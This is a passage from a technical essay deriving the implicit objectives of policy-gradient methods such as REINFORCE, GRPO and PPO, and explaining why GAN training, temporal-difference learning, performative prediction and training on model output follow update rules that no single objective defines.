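By the chain rule, w(p)∇p is the gradient of h(p) for any function h whose slope is w. The algorithm therefore performs stochastic gradient ascent on the average of h(p) over the questions, and the weights determine h.

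REINFORCE gives a correct answer a weight of 1 and a wrong answer a weight of 0. The gap between the two weights is always 1, so h(p) = p, and the algorithm performs gradient ascent on the average probability of a correct answer.

Rejection sampling averages ∇ln π over only the right answers and skips the question if there are none. The expected value of ∇ln π among right answers is ∇p/p, the gradient of ln p. Because questions with no right answer are skipped, the expected update only approximates this gradient. With M samples, the objective's slope with respect to p is (1 − (1 − p)^M)/p, which approaches 1/p, the slope of ln p, as M grows.

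Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. In the idealised case, with the true mean p and the true standard deviation √(p(1 − p)), the expected update is

E[(R − p) ∇ln π] / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇p / √(p(1 − p))

because the baseline p contributes nothing. The function with this slope is 2 arcsin √p. To check, the derivative of arcsin u is 1/√(1 − u²), and with u = √p the chain rule gives 2 · 1/√(1 − p) · 1/(2√p).

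The slope h′(p) is the weight each method puts on raising a question's success probability. The last two columns use the exact formulas for 16 answers per question, without the small constant that GRPO implementations add to the standard deviation.

| Method | h(p), idealised | h′ at p = 0.01 | h′ at p = 0.5 | 16 answers, p = 0.01 | 16 answers, p = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REINFORCE | p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
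| Rejection sampling | ln p | 100 | 2 | 14.9 | 2.0 |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin √p | about 10 | 2 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

Only the ratio between the questions' weights matters, since adjusting the step size can cancel a common factor. In the idealised case, the hard question gets five times the weight of the even one under GRPO and fifty times under rejection sampling. With groups of 16 answers, these ratios fall to about 2 and 7, because most groups contain no right answer to the hard question. A larger group therefore reduces the noise in REINFORCE but changes the objective of GRPO and rejection sampling.

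Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, derived the arcsine independently. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the objective, unlike subtracting a baseline, although people often present both as ways of reducing variance. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes policy-gradient algorithms for language models as all optimising the same expected reward, which is a fair account of what their designers want but not of GRPO's expected update.

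Davis and Recht also show how to choose the weights for a given smooth h. Setting b_s − a_s to h′(s/(M − 1)) gives a close match when M is large. For example, dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation makes h approximately the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).

### When the choice of function matters

All these functions increase with p. If the policy space is rich enough and training finds the global maximum, the choice of h makes no difference, because every version of the objective is highest when the model answers every question correctly with probability 1. Davis and Recht compare this to choosing between two standard classification losses, which rank the same classifiers best on separable data. They see no reason to prefer any h to plain p, though they expect the best choice to depend on the task.

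With a single question, h affects only the speed of training, because h′(p)∇p always points in the same direction as ∇p. For the model with one log-odds parameter and very small steps, raising p from 0.01 to 0.5 takes about 108 units of training time (number of steps times step size) with gradient ascent on p, 20 on 2 arcsin √p and 6 on ln p. A larger step size would remove this difference for one question, but not for a mixture of easy and hard questions, where h also changes the direction of the update.

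The optimum itself can change if the policy space is too small. Suppose a model can't tell three questions apart, so it gives answer A with the same probability q on each. A is right for two of the questions and wrong for the third.

- The average of p is highest at q = 1, where the model always gives A and its accuracy is 2/3.
- The average of ln p is highest at q = 2/3, where its accuracy is only 5/9.
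- The average of 2 arcsin √p is highest at q = 1, as for p.

Whether the second solution is worse depends on how the policy is used. If a user can sample eight answers and check them, the policy with q = 2/3 produces a right answer 98.7% of the time on average, while the policy with q = 1 still gets the third question wrong on every attempt.

The probability of at least one right answer in k attempts, usually called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, up to a constant at each order, ln p is the sum of pass@1, half of pass@2, a third of pass@3 and so on. Plain reinforcement learning keeps only the first term, while averaging over the right answers among M samples keeps the first M. The paper's method, MaxRL, adds a baseline to the averaging estimator.

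Its experiments suggest that the choice of h has large effects in practice. The team trained a transformer with about 3 million parameters to solve a million different mazes, and a version of REINFORCE with 128 attempts per maze did worse than MaxRL with 4. The team also trained an image classifier by rewarding correct guesses. REINFORCE made no meaningful progress from its low starting accuracy, while MaxRL with enough samples came close to ordinary training on the log loss. Finally, the team trained language models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 maths problems. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four test sets, and with a perfect checker it needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples for the same coverage.

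One would expect h to matter when training is limited, parameters are shared and many questions are hard, as in these runs. The results don't contradict the shared optimum, which none of the runs reached, but they are evidence against treating the choice of h as a detail.

Another objective may work better than the logarithm. Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, considers a family of objectives with h′(p) = p^(−g), where g = 0 gives plain reinforcement learning and g = 1 gives the logarithm. A larger g also makes the updates larger, so at a fixed learning rate it can look better only because the steps are longer. After correcting for step length, Zheng finds that the best g depends on the metric, on how strongly each question's success probability responds to a change in the parameters, and on noise. Giving a question a high weight achieves little if its success probability barely responds. The analysis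 is theoretical, with a stylised example and no training runs, so it doesn't show which g to use for a real model.

If the model never answers a question correctly, p is 0 and every sampled reward is 0, so the update is zero whatever the weights. This is why Davis and Recht stress that the base model must already succeed some of the time.

### The penalty for leaving a reference model

If a question has several correct responses, the reward doesn't say how to divide the probability among them. Every distribution over correct responses has the same expected reward, so the result depends on the procedure, as it did for the one equation with two unknowns. Training can also push a model towards odd responses that exploit a flaw in the reward. Designers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the model before reinforcement learning:

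J(π) = E_π[R] − β E_π[ln(π/π_ref)]

The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from π_ref. It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. Maximising J is the same problem as finding the teacher q in Hu and Xing's standard equation, with α equal to β, the reference model in place of p_θ and the reward as the experience function. The formula for q then simplifies to the best policy here:

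π\* = π_ref · exp(R/β)/Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1.

With right-or-wrong rewards, the optimum multiplies the probability of every right response by e^(1/β) and then rescales. If the reference model succeeds with probability 0.1 and β = 0.5, the multiplier is e², or 7.39, and the success probability becomes

0.1 × 7.39 / (0.1 × 7.39 + 0.9) = 0.45

The penalty also determines how the optimal policy divides probability among correct responses, which all earn the same reward. If the reference model gives two correct responses probabilities of 0.08 and 0.02, the optimal policy gives them 0.36 and 0.09, keeping the ratio of four to one.

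With this penalty, different functions h no longer share an optimum. Replacing E_π[R] by h(p) changes the multiplier to exp(h′(p\*)/β), where p\* is the success probability at the optimum, so p\* appears on both sides of the equation. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves that pass@k with this penalty has a unique optimum of this form. Solving the equation numerically for a reference success probability of 0.1 gives:

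| Function in place of the expected reward | p\* with β = 0.5 | p\* with β = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| pass@4 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| ln p | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| 2 arcsin √p | 1.00 | 0.26 |

Under GRPO's function, a penalty weight β of 0.5 has almost no effect on the final success probability, because the weight h′ is never below 2 and grows without limit as p approaches 1, so it always outweighs the penalty. A β tuned for one algorithm therefore can't be carried over to another. *Bottom-up Policy Optimization*, among others, sets β to zero in its training runs.

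### Clipping, and an objective that changes with each batch

Generating responses is expensive, so Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) uses each batch for several updates. After the first update the responses come from an old policy, and each needs the weight ρ = π_θ/π_old to correct for this. PPO then maximises

E_old[min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)]

where A is the advantage, meaning the reward minus a baseline, and "clip" limits ρ to the stated range. PPO gets the baseline from a second network, usually trained by temporal-difference learning. GRPO keeps the clipping but uses the group's rewards to compute A. For language models, as *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) sets out, it applies the ratio to each token separately.

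Consider a question with single-token answers and an old success probability of 0.2. GRPO's advantages are √(0.8/0.2) = 2 for a right answer and −√(0.2/0.8) = −0.5 for a wrong one. Without clipping, the objective for a new success probability p is

2p − 0.5(1 − p) = 2.5(p − 0.2)

This is a straight line with slope 2.5, which is the slope of 2 arcsin √p at p = 0.2. In other words, the batch objective is the tangent to h at the old policy. With ε = 0.2, and with all right answers rising in proportion, clipping flattens it in two stages:

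| New p | Rise in 2 arcsin √p | Batch objective, no clipping | Batch objective, clipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 0.60 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.16 |

The right answers reach their limit of 1.2 times the old probability at p = 0.24, and the wrong answers reach their limit of 0.8 times the old probability at p = 0.36. Above p = 0.36 the objective is flat, so this batch no longer raises p, but updates for other questions may still raise it.

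The next batch starts from the policy the last one produced. If that policy has p = 0.36, the new tangent has slope 2.08, the value returns to zero and the clipping limits move. PPO-style training thus optimises a series of different functions, each of which approximates h reasonably well only near its own starting point.

Thrampoulidis and colleagues point out that if one reads the formula as a single objective, with the old policy set equal to the new one everywhere, it is zero for every policy, because the advantages in a group always sum to zero. A plot of this quantity at the start of each batch would therefore stay at zero while the model's accuracy rose from 20% to 90%. The function that training climbs from batch to batch is 2 arcsin √p, which doesn't appear in the formula. Training matches this function exactly only with large groups and one update per batch, when ρ = 1 and clipping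 never applies. With several updates per batch, they treat the match as an approximation.

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analysed the case where training fully solves each batch problem, with the penalty but without clipping. The advantages stay fixed at their old values within a batch, so each optimum has the exponential form above. The new odds of success equal the reference odds multiplied by exp(1/(β√(p(1 − p)))), where p is the old success probability. With a reference probability of 0.1 and β = 2, the success probability rises from 0.10 to 0.37, falls to 0.24, and then settles near 0.26. This matches the optimum in the earlier table, so in this example the changing batch objectives lead to the maximum of one fixed function. Convergence isn't guaranteed for every β, but Mroueh proves that any limit of the sequence has a higher success probability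 than the reference model.

To test this, Mroueh trained a model of half a billion parameters on school maths problems with β = 0.1. Its average success on test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. The success rate oscillated on some questions, as the formula predicts, and barely moved on those the model had never solved. However, with β = 0.1 the formula multiplies the odds of success by at least e²⁰, or about 485 million, so nearly every question with any initial success should have ended close to 100%. The optimum of the penalised objective was therefore a poor guide to where this run would stop. Mroueh attributes the gap to statistical and computational errors. The formula also assumes that the model can change its answers to each question independently, but training on one question changes the answers to others.

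### Tasks that no reward can express

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that anything we mean by a goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested a precise version of this for Markov rewards, which depend on the current state and action but not on earlier history. They proved that for some tasks, no Markov reward gives every acceptable policy a higher return than every unacceptable one.

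A small example shows why. An agent passes through two states in turn, whatever it does, and chooses action 1 or 2 in each. The acceptable policies are those that choose different actions in the two states. Write V₁₂ for the return from choosing 1 and then 2. Each return is a reward from the first state plus a discounted reward from the second, so

V₁₂ + V₂₁ = V₁₁ + V₂₂

If both acceptable policies had higher returns than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right. For a similar reason, no reward can express the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is only the agent's position. Such tasks aren't rare. When Abel and colleagues drew sets of acceptable policies at random in small environments, they found some inexpressible sets under nearly all the conditions they tried. They also gave an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward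 or determines that none exists.

The example depends on what counts as the state. If the second state records the first action, a reward of 1 for choosing a different action there solves the problem. In a language model, the state contains every earlier token, so a reward can depend on anything in the response.

It still can't express every preference about the policy as a whole. Suppose a designer wants a model to give each of two good answers half the time. The even mixture earns the average of their rewards, r_A and r_B, which is never more than the larger one, so no reward on single responses can make the mixture the only optimum. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove limits of this kind for three classes of task, including tasks with several objectives and tasks that involve attitudes to risk. They find that Markov rewards can't express most of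 the tasks in these classes.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a 2023 theorem by Bowling and colleagues about agents whose policies may depend on their whole history. For these agents, a Markov reward can represent a preference over policies exactly when the preference satisfies the four standard axioms of expected utility and a fifth axiom. The fifth roughly requires that putting the same experience before two outcomes scales the difference between them by the discount. The theorem assumes a particular link between preferring a policy and preferring its outcomes, and Abel and Ho note that other links are possible.

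These limits apply to rewards, but the objective in the three-part description can be any function that assigns each policy a number. The average of ln p and the KL penalty are both such functions, and neither is the expected value of a fixed reward on single answers. With a constant reward and a reference model that gives each of the two good answers half the time, the even mixture is the only optimum of the penalised objective. An objective could even assign 1 to every acceptable policy and 0 to all others, which would express any set of acceptable policies. Gradient ascent could not optimise it, because its slope is zero almost everywhere.

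## Training that settles at a fixed point no objective defines

GRPO's idealised expected update is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p, a function its designers never wrote down, so the three-part description still fits once we correct the objective. For some widely used training methods, correcting the objective isn't possible, because their updates are well defined and often converge but are not the gradient of any function.

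### A test for gradients

An update rule can be written as θ ← θ + η u(θ), where u(θ) is the average change in each parameter per unit of step size. If u is the gradient of a smooth function J, then ∂uᵢ/∂θⱼ and ∂uⱼ/∂θᵢ are both second derivatives of J with respect to the same two parameters. The order of differentiation doesn't matter for smooth functions, so the two are equal and the matrix of partial derivatives ∂uᵢ/∂θⱼ is symmetric. Conversely, if u is smooth on the whole parameter space and the matrix is symmetric everywhere, integrating u along paths from a chosen starting point gives a function J, called a potential, whose gradient is u.

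Gradient descent on the four points from the first section passes the test. Increasing b by one unit changes the update in a by −2 times the average x, which is −3, and increasing a by one unit changes the update in b by the same amount.

With one parameter the matrix has a single entry, so a potential always exists. Failing the test also rules out less than it may seem to. If we halve the step size for b alone, the two rates become −3 and −1.5, but small steps still lower the loss. (A theorem in the next section treats such rules as gradient descent with a different measure of distance.)

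Failure usually occurs when a formula contains the parameters twice and the rule differentiates only one occurrence. Let F(θ, θ′) be a loss in which θ′ is a second copy of the parameters. The rule steps down the slope of F in θ while holding θ′ fixed, then sets θ′ to the new θ. The matrix of the update's derivatives contains the second derivatives of F in θ, which are symmetric, plus the mixed derivatives in θ and θ′, which need not be. If training settles at θ\*, the slope of F(θ, θ\*) in θ is zero at θ = θ\*, but θ\* need not minimise F(θ, θ).

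| Method | What the rule differentiates | What it holds fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two opposed players | each player's own parameters | the opponent's parameters |
| Temporal-difference learning | the estimate for the present state | the estimate for the next state |
| Policy gradient without the outer discount | the value of each state | how often the policy visits each state |
| Retraining on data the model affects | the loss on the present data | the effect of the model on the data |

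GRPO also freezes a copy of the policy, but in the idealised right-or-wrong case its mixed derivatives happen to be symmetric.

### Two players on one function

Suppose one player controls x and tries to lower the product xy, while another controls y and tries to raise it. If both follow their own slopes at once, the updates are

x ← x − ηy

y ← y + ηx

The solution is (0, 0), where neither player can gain by moving alone. The update direction is (−y, x), so the matrix has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). It is antisymmetric, meaning that swapping rows and columns reverses every sign, and no potential exists. The direction is always at right angles to the line from the solution. Expanding the squares gives

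(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

With η = 0.1, each step multiplies the distance from the solution by √1.01, and 100 steps multiply it by 1.64. Smaller steps slow the growth but don't reverse it. The same calculation appears in *Global Convergence to the Equilibrium of GANs using Variational Inequalities* (2018), which concludes that no schedule of step sizes makes these simultaneous updates converge. With infinitely small steps, the players circle the solution at a constant distance.

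*Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) splits the matrix of any such game into a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part. If the matrix is purely symmetric, training is ordinary gradient descent on some function. A purely antisymmetric matrix gives dynamics that conserve a quantity, here x² + y², as a frictionless physical system conserves energy. Most games have both parts.

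Small changes to the procedure change the outcome completely. All the runs below start at (1, 0) with η = 0.1:

| Rule | Distance from the solution after 100 steps |
| --- | --- |
| Both players move at once | 1.64 |
| The players take turns | 1.02 |
| Extragradient: take a trial step, then apply its slopes from the original point | 0.61 |
| Both move at once, and the y player pays a penalty of ½y² | 0.008 |

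The game matters because it is a simple version of a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, study a GAN with two parameters. All the real data equal 0, the generator always outputs the number x, and the discriminator gives a number z the score yz. With a linear loss this is exactly the xy game, and with the usual loss the parameters circle in the same way. The discriminator's slope pushes the generator towards the data, but that slope is steepest when the generator reaches the data, so the generator overshoots.

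"Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?" proves that penalising the discriminator's slope at the data restores convergence when training starts near the solution. The failure to converge that it describes also requires data confined to a thin subset of the possible inputs. Earlier work had proved local convergence for data spread over the whole input space, but photographs are probably closer to the thin case.

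Training can diverge in practice even when theory guarantees local convergence. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on images of 1,000 equally common kinds. Penalising the discriminator's slope only at real images is enough for local convergence in theory, but training diverged early. Training was stable when they penalised the slope at both real and generated images. With both penalties, the network produced 693 of the 1,000 kinds when trained with the classic loss, and all 1,000 when trained with a loss that compares each generated image with a real one.

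If the designers retrained the discriminator to its optimum after every generator step, the generator would have an objective, which is to minimise a measure of distance between the real and generated distributions. In practice, they train the discriminator for only a few steps each time. Letcher and colleagues point out that without a single objective, there is no loss curve to monitor, and that neither network's loss is a good guide to image quality.

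Language models are now trained this way too. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025), a student model learns to imitate a teacher whose token probabilities are unavailable, using reinforcement learning with a discriminator's score as the reward. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the ideal score for a response is the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's, plus a constant for each prompt. Suppose the teacher answers in style A 80% of the time and in style B 20%, and the student does the reverse. The reward for A then exceeds the reward for B by ln 16, or about 2.77. Once the student matches the teacher, the gap is zero. Because the reward changes as the student learns, the reward at any one moment isn't the goal of the whole run.

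This moving reward can make training unstable. When Ma and colleagues drew half of each discriminator batch from earlier versions of the student, rather than using only the latest version, scores on judged chat benchmarks rose by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points on average. The discriminator's accuracy also fell below chance only once, instead of six times. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) uses a similar mixture of old and new samples, and describes cycling between outputs and forgetting by the discriminator as common failures.

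### Temporal-difference learning

PPO's baseline usually comes from a network that estimates the value V(s) of each state, meaning the expected discounted return from s onwards under a given policy. Training it on complete returns would be ordinary regression. Temporal-difference (TD) learning doesn't wait for the episode to end. When the agent moves from s to s′ and receives the reward r, it computes

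δ = r + γV_θ(s′) − V_θ(s)

θ ← θ + α δ ∇V_θ(s)

where α is the step size. The rule relies on the Bellman equation: true values satisfy V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)], so δ should average zero. It resembles gradient descent on ½δ², but V_θ(s′) also depends on θ, and TD treats it as a fixed target. *Target-Based Temporal Difference Learning* (2019) describes each update as a gradient step on a new loss, built from the current estimates, and notes that the steps together don't follow the gradient of any one objective.

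Suppose an agent goes round three states, 1 → 2 → 3 → 1, receiving a reward of 1 on leaving state 1 and nothing elsewhere. With one parameter per state, the average updates are, up to a common factor,

u₁ = 1 + γv₂ − v₁

u₂ = γv₃ − v₂

u₃ = γv₁ − v₃

The first update changes by γ per unit of v₂, but the second doesn't depend on v₁, so the matrix of derivatives isn't symmetric. TD still converges, and with γ = 0.9 it settles at the correct values, 3.69, 2.99 and 3.32.

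To see why, let e₁, e₂ and e₃ be the errors in the three estimates. For small steps, half the sum of their squares changes at the rate

γ(e₁e₂ + e₂e₃ + e₃e₁) − (e₁² + e₂² + e₃²)

The first bracket is never larger than the second, because e₁e₂ is at most the average of e₁² and e₂², and likewise for the other pairs. So the total is at most −(1 − γ) times the sum of squares, which means the errors shrink.

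*Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting* (Liu and Olshevsky, 2020) extends this argument to estimates that are weighted sums of fixed features of each state. The antisymmetric part of the matrix adds a sideways component to the update but doesn't affect its progress towards the fixed point, which matches that of gradient descent on a quadratic function. This function combines the average squared error with the average squared change in error from one state to the next. Nobody can write it down without already knowing the fixed point, so it explains the convergence but couldn't have been the designers' objective.

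Whether TD passes the symmetry test depends on the environment and the policy as well as the algorithm. Ollivier (2018) proves in *Approximate Temporal Difference Learning is a Gradient Descent for Reversible Policies* that TD is exact gradient descent when, in the long run, the agent makes every move as often as its reverse. An agent going round the three states meets this condition if it is equally likely to go in either direction, but not if it only goes one way.

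With fewer features than states, TD's fixed point also may not be the best fit the features allow. If the estimates for the three states must be w, 2w and 0, TD settles at w = 0.31, while w = 1.93 gives the smallest squared error against the true values. A potential exists because there is only one parameter, but its optimum is at TD's fixed point rather than at the best fit. In general, the error at the fixed point is at most a fixed multiple of the smallest error the features allow, and the multiple depends on the discount.

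These guarantees require on-policy data, meaning data from the policy whose values TD is estimating. *Off-policy methods with approximation*, a set of lecture slides, gives an example where off-policy training diverges, using two states with estimates w and 2w and a reward of zero. Suppose training repeatedly uses the move from the first state to the second and never the move out of the second. Then δ = (2γ − 1)w, and each update multiplies w by 1 + α(2γ − 1). With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, w rises from 10 to 10.98, then 12.06, and reaches about 115,000 after 100 updates, although the correct value is 0. On-policy data would also include the move out of the second state. If that move led to a state with an estimate of 0, its update would multiply w by 0.6, so one update on each move would reduce w by about a third.

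This example also has a single parameter and hence a potential, so asymmetry isn't what makes its updates diverge. The one-way cycle converges even though it has no potential. Convergence therefore has to be proved separately, whatever the result of the symmetry test.

Baird's counterexample is a complete environment in which the same thing happens. It has seven states, eight weights and a reward that is always zero. One action leads to the seventh state, and the other leads to one of the remaining six at random. The policy under evaluation always takes the first action, while the policy that collects the data takes it one time in seven. Setting every weight to zero gives the right values, yet the weights diverge for any positive step size, even when the updates use exact averages instead of random samples. Updating each state in proportion to how often the evaluated policy visits it restores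 convergence.

The slides call the combination of function approximation, learning estimates from other estimates, and off-policy data the "deadly triad". Their claim that any two of the three are safe does not hold for neural networks, since TD with nonlinear estimates can diverge even on-policy, as Liu and Olshevsky note.

One could replace TD with true gradient descent on the squared error δ², which has an objective by construction. *An Experimental Comparison Between Temporal Difference and Residual Gradient* (Yin, Luo and colleagues, 2022) compared the two in four small deterministic environments, using neural networks that estimate the value of each action. In a grid world, TD found a good policy in all 80 trials, while the true gradient found a bad one in 38. In one trial, the true gradient reached a loss of about 10⁻⁹ with a bad policy, while TD had a higher loss, 10⁻⁵, with a good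 one.

Each step has a reward of −0.01 and γ is 0.95, so a value of −0.2 for every ordinary state satisfies −0.2 = −0.01 + 0.95 × (−0.2). These equal values don't show which way the goal lies. The true gradient also adjusts the estimate for the next state, and it lowered the estimate for the goal itself to −1.26. This offset the goal's reward of 1, which would otherwise have ruled the solution out, because 1 + 0.95 × (−1.26) is again about −0.2. Fixing the value of final states at zero, the usual convention, would prevent this particular failure. Still, following the true gradient of a reasonable-looking loss isn't always better than using a rule with no objective.

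### The dropped discount factor

For episodes with several steps, the REINFORCE gradient of the discounted return is

∇J = E[Σ γᵗ Q(sₜ, aₜ) ∇ln π(aₜ | sₜ)]

where Q(s, a) is the expected discounted return after taking action a in state s. Most implementations keep the discount inside Q but omit the outer factor γᵗ. There is a practical reason to do so: with γ = 0.99, that factor is below 0.007 by step 500, so training would almost ignore the later parts of a long episode.

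Nota and Thomas (2020), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, asked whether the shortened update is the gradient of some other objective, and proved that in general it isn't. They first rewrite it as

u(θ) = Σ d(s) ∇V(s)

where d(s) is the probability of starting in s plus (1 − γ) times the expected number of later visits to s. Changing the policy changes both d and V, but the update contains only the slope of V. Differentiating u again gives a symmetric term from V and a term that multiplies the slopes of d by the slopes of V, which can be asymmetric.

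Their example takes two steps. The agent continues from the first state with probability p and otherwise stops. In the second state, it has probability q of picking the action that earns a reward of 1. Each probability has its own log-odds parameter. The updates are γp(1 − p)q for the first parameter and pq(1 − q) for the second, and their cross-derivatives differ by a factor of γ. At p = q = ½ and γ = 0.9, the cross-derivatives are 0.056 and 0.063. The asymmetry does no harm here, because the update is the gradient of pq with a smaller step for the first parameter.

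In another of their examples it leads to the worst possible policy. The agent has one parameter, which sets the probability p of choosing action 1 in every state, and γ is 0. An episode contains these rewards:

| | First step | Second step | Final step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent chooses action 1 | +1 | −2 | +100 if it chose action 1 at the second step |
| Agent chooses action 2 | −1 | +2 | −100 if it chose action 2 at the second step |

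With γ = 0, the correct gradient counts only the first step. It equals 2p(1 − p), so it raises p. The undiscounted gradient, 198p(1 − p), also raises p. The shortened update adds 2p(1 − p) from the first step and −4p(1 − p) from the second. The total is −2p(1 − p), so the update keeps lowering p. The policy approaches always choosing action 2, which has the lowest return under both objectives (−1 with the discount and −99 without).

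The parameter goes to minus infinity, so only the policy has a limit. Because there is only one parameter, the update does have a potential, −2p, which is an objective, though a bad one. Nota and Thomas chose γ = 0 to keep the example short, and say that long episodes allow similar examples at γ = 0.99.

They also surveyed the eight policy-gradient algorithms in Stable Baselines, a popular code library: A3C, ACER, ACKTR, DDPG, PPO, SAC, TD3 and TRPO. All eight omit the outer discount, and only one of the original papers points this out. The papers on A3C and ACKTR make false statements about which gradient they compute, and the paper on SAC overstates a justification for leaving the factor out.

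A revision from October 2026 notes that the theorem covers the plain on-policy update, while several of the eight algorithms reuse old data or add other terms, and that PPO's objective for a single batch does have a gradient. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) suggests treating the shortened update as a biased approximation to the undiscounted gradient. This fits common practice, since people usually report undiscounted scores for these algorithms. Nota and Thomas accept that the algorithms work well in practice and say the reason is still unknown.

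The problem disappears at γ = 1, because the factor 1 − γ is zero, d no longer depends on the policy, and the update is the true gradient of the undiscounted return. Language-model training appears to fall under this case, at least with GRPO. The formula that Ma and colleagues use gives each response a single reward and has no discount, and an episode with one action has no later steps to discount. This evidence comes from one paper, and other developers may do something different. A discount across tokens or across the steps of a long agent task would bring the problem back.

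### Models that change their own data

Supervised learning can have the same structure when people act on the predictions. If a bank's model predicts that an applicant will default, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes this with a map from each model θ to D(θ), the distribution of the data after θ is deployed. Training then has two natural targets. A stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data that its own deployment causes. An optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data that it would itself cause.

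Suppose a model predicts one number, t, and deploying it produces data with mean 1 + 0.5t. The loss is half the squared error plus a penalty of ¼t². Retraining on data with mean m gives t = m/1.5, so each round replaces t with (2 + t)/3. The risk in this table omits a constant for the spread of the data.

| Deployed t | Mean of the data it causes | Risk on those data | t after retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
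| 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| 0.667 | 1.333 | 0.333 | 0.889 |
| 0.889 | 1.444 | 0.352 | 0.963 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.375 | 1 |

Retraining settles at t = 1. With the shift included, however, the risk is ½(1 − 0.5t)² + ¼t², which is lowest at t = 2/3. The first round of retraining happens to reach this optimum, and the second moves t from 0.667 to 0.889. On the data available then, the move lowers the risk from 0.333 to 0.296, so it would pass a test on held-out data. After deployment the data shift again and the risk rises to 0.352.

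Single gradient steps reach the same point as full retraining. The slope with the data held fixed is t − 1, which is the gradient of ½(t − 1)². With one parameter, such a function had to exist, so the problem here is again a wrong objective. With two predictions, there may be no objective at all. If the first shifts the data for the second by half its own size and the second has no effect on the first, the cross-derivatives are 0.5 and 0, whereas those of a gradient would be equal.

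Retraining doesn't always settle. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a unique stable model if the data respond weakly enough to the model, relative to the curvature of the loss. If the mean in the example were 1 + 2t, retraining from 0 would give 0.67, 1.56, 2.74 and so on, growing without limit. In one of their own examples, predictions lie between 0 and 1, and every outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least ½ and 1 otherwise. Retraining on squared error then alternates between predicting 0 and 1 for ever, and each prediction has the largest possible error on the outcomes it produces.

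They also prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when the response is weak and the loss is strongly curved. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) stresses that the two can otherwise be far apart, and gives conditions under which one can minimise the shifted risk directly. This is harder than finding a stable model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that checking whether a model is stable requires only the data it causes, but checking whether it is optimal requires knowing what data every other model would have caused.

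The optimum isn't always what one would want, either. In one case of Perdomo and colleagues' coin example, an event's probability is 0.7 plus a tenth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds one half. The stable forecast is 0.722, which matches the probability of the event once that forecast is made. The optimal forecast is 0.75, and its squared error is slightly lower (0.2000 against 0.2006) because the higher forecast makes the outcome more predictable. But the event then happens with probability only 0.725, so a forecaster who wants accurate probabilities should prefer the stable model.

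### Training on a model's own output

An extreme case is a generative model trained on its predecessor's output. With unlimited samples and a perfect fit, each model reproduces its predecessor exactly, so every distribution is a fixed point and the loss does not determine which one training reaches. With finite samples, sampling noise changes the distribution from one generation to the next.

Suppose a phrase appears in 1% of texts, and each new model copies its frequency in 100 texts written by the previous model. The chance that none of the first 100 contains the phrase is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, and after that no later model can produce it. The average frequency over many repetitions stays at 1%, so only chance removes the phrase. If a tenth of every training set is instead real text, and the present model uses the phrase with frequency q, the next one will use it with an expected frequency of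 0.001 + 0.9q. The only fixed point of this rule is the true 1%, and a lost phrase can come back.

Research on this process, known as model collapse, broadly agrees with the example. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) lists proofs from 2024 and 2025 that mixing in real data at each round mitigates collapse for methods including linear models, kernel methods and maximum likelihood. *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models* (2026) describes experiments on image models in which quality or diversity collapsed within a few generations unless each generation received enough fresh real images.

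*Context Collapse* (2026) reports a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. This need not contradict the findings on mixing, because a model can stop improving without degenerating. If 0.1% of the training texts come from a source that never uses the phrase, its frequency converges to 0.999% instead of 1%, and more data from the same mixture won't remove this tiny error. The 2026 review also describes recovery from collapse as nearly impossible. In the phrase example, that is true only while no real text enters the loop.

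## Whether every learner can be rewritten as minimising something

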